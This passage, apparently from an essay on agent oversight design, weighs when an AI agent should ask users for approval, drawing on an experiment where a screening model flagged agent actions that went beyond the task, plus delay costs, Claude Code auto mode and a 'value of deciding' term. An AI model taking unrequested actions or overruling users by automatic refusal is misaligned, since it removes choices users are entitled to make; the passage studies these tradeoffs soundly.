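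In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model screened the 18 actions and passed ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants saw eight fewer prompts than the group that reviewed every action, but blocked a similar share of the seven (53.9% versus 59.6%). This supports the assumption that people catch about half of the unwanted deals when the questions are well chosen.

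The model flagged all seven actions, so it would have blocked more of them by refusing automatically. But half of the participants in that group approved the travel insurance. Some may not have been paying attention, and others may have decided the insurance was worth $12. Automatic refusal would have protected the inattentive participants but overruled the others, and the model could not distinguish between them.

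### Delay and the value of deciding

The formula includes the 30 seconds a user spends on a question but not the hours the question may wait for an answer. Suppose one offer in 50 lapses while the agent waits, and the user loses $10 each time. Delay then adds an average of 20 cents per question, more than the 17 cents for the user's reading time. That comes to $40 a month for 200 questions and $2 for ten. A digest causes no delay because the agent has already acted.

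Approval requests delay long tasks most. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. One engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished pieces of work in the morning. If the agent had needed approval soon after it started, it would have waited all night.

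The timing of the agent's questions also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) treats this as a scheduling problem, since an early mistake can spoil later steps. Its 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming only at the end. In a broadband search, asking how long the user expects to stay at their address is more useful before the agent compares plans than after it has picked one.

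The formula also leaves out the value of deciding for oneself. If an email is well written and does no harm, L is zero, so by the formula asking about it is never worthwhile. Yet the students in Pochampally and colleagues' study wanted to see their email before the agent sent it, even though most thought it was fine. Anthropic chose the customers featured in Vorwerck's article, and all of them praise auto mode, but some of their engineers also want messages to other people checked before they are sent. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. The Nuro engineer reviews comments on colleagues' code before they go out.

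One can add this to the formula as v, the value the user places on making the choice, so that asking is worthwhile when p × d × L + v > c. v may be large for a message to a friend and negative for the renewal of a $3 subscription, which some people would pay not to think about. The agent can't work out v from the size of the possible loss, so the user has to say which decisions they want to make themselves. Someone who likes to choose their own hotels has a reason to want to be asked even if the agent would have booked the same room.
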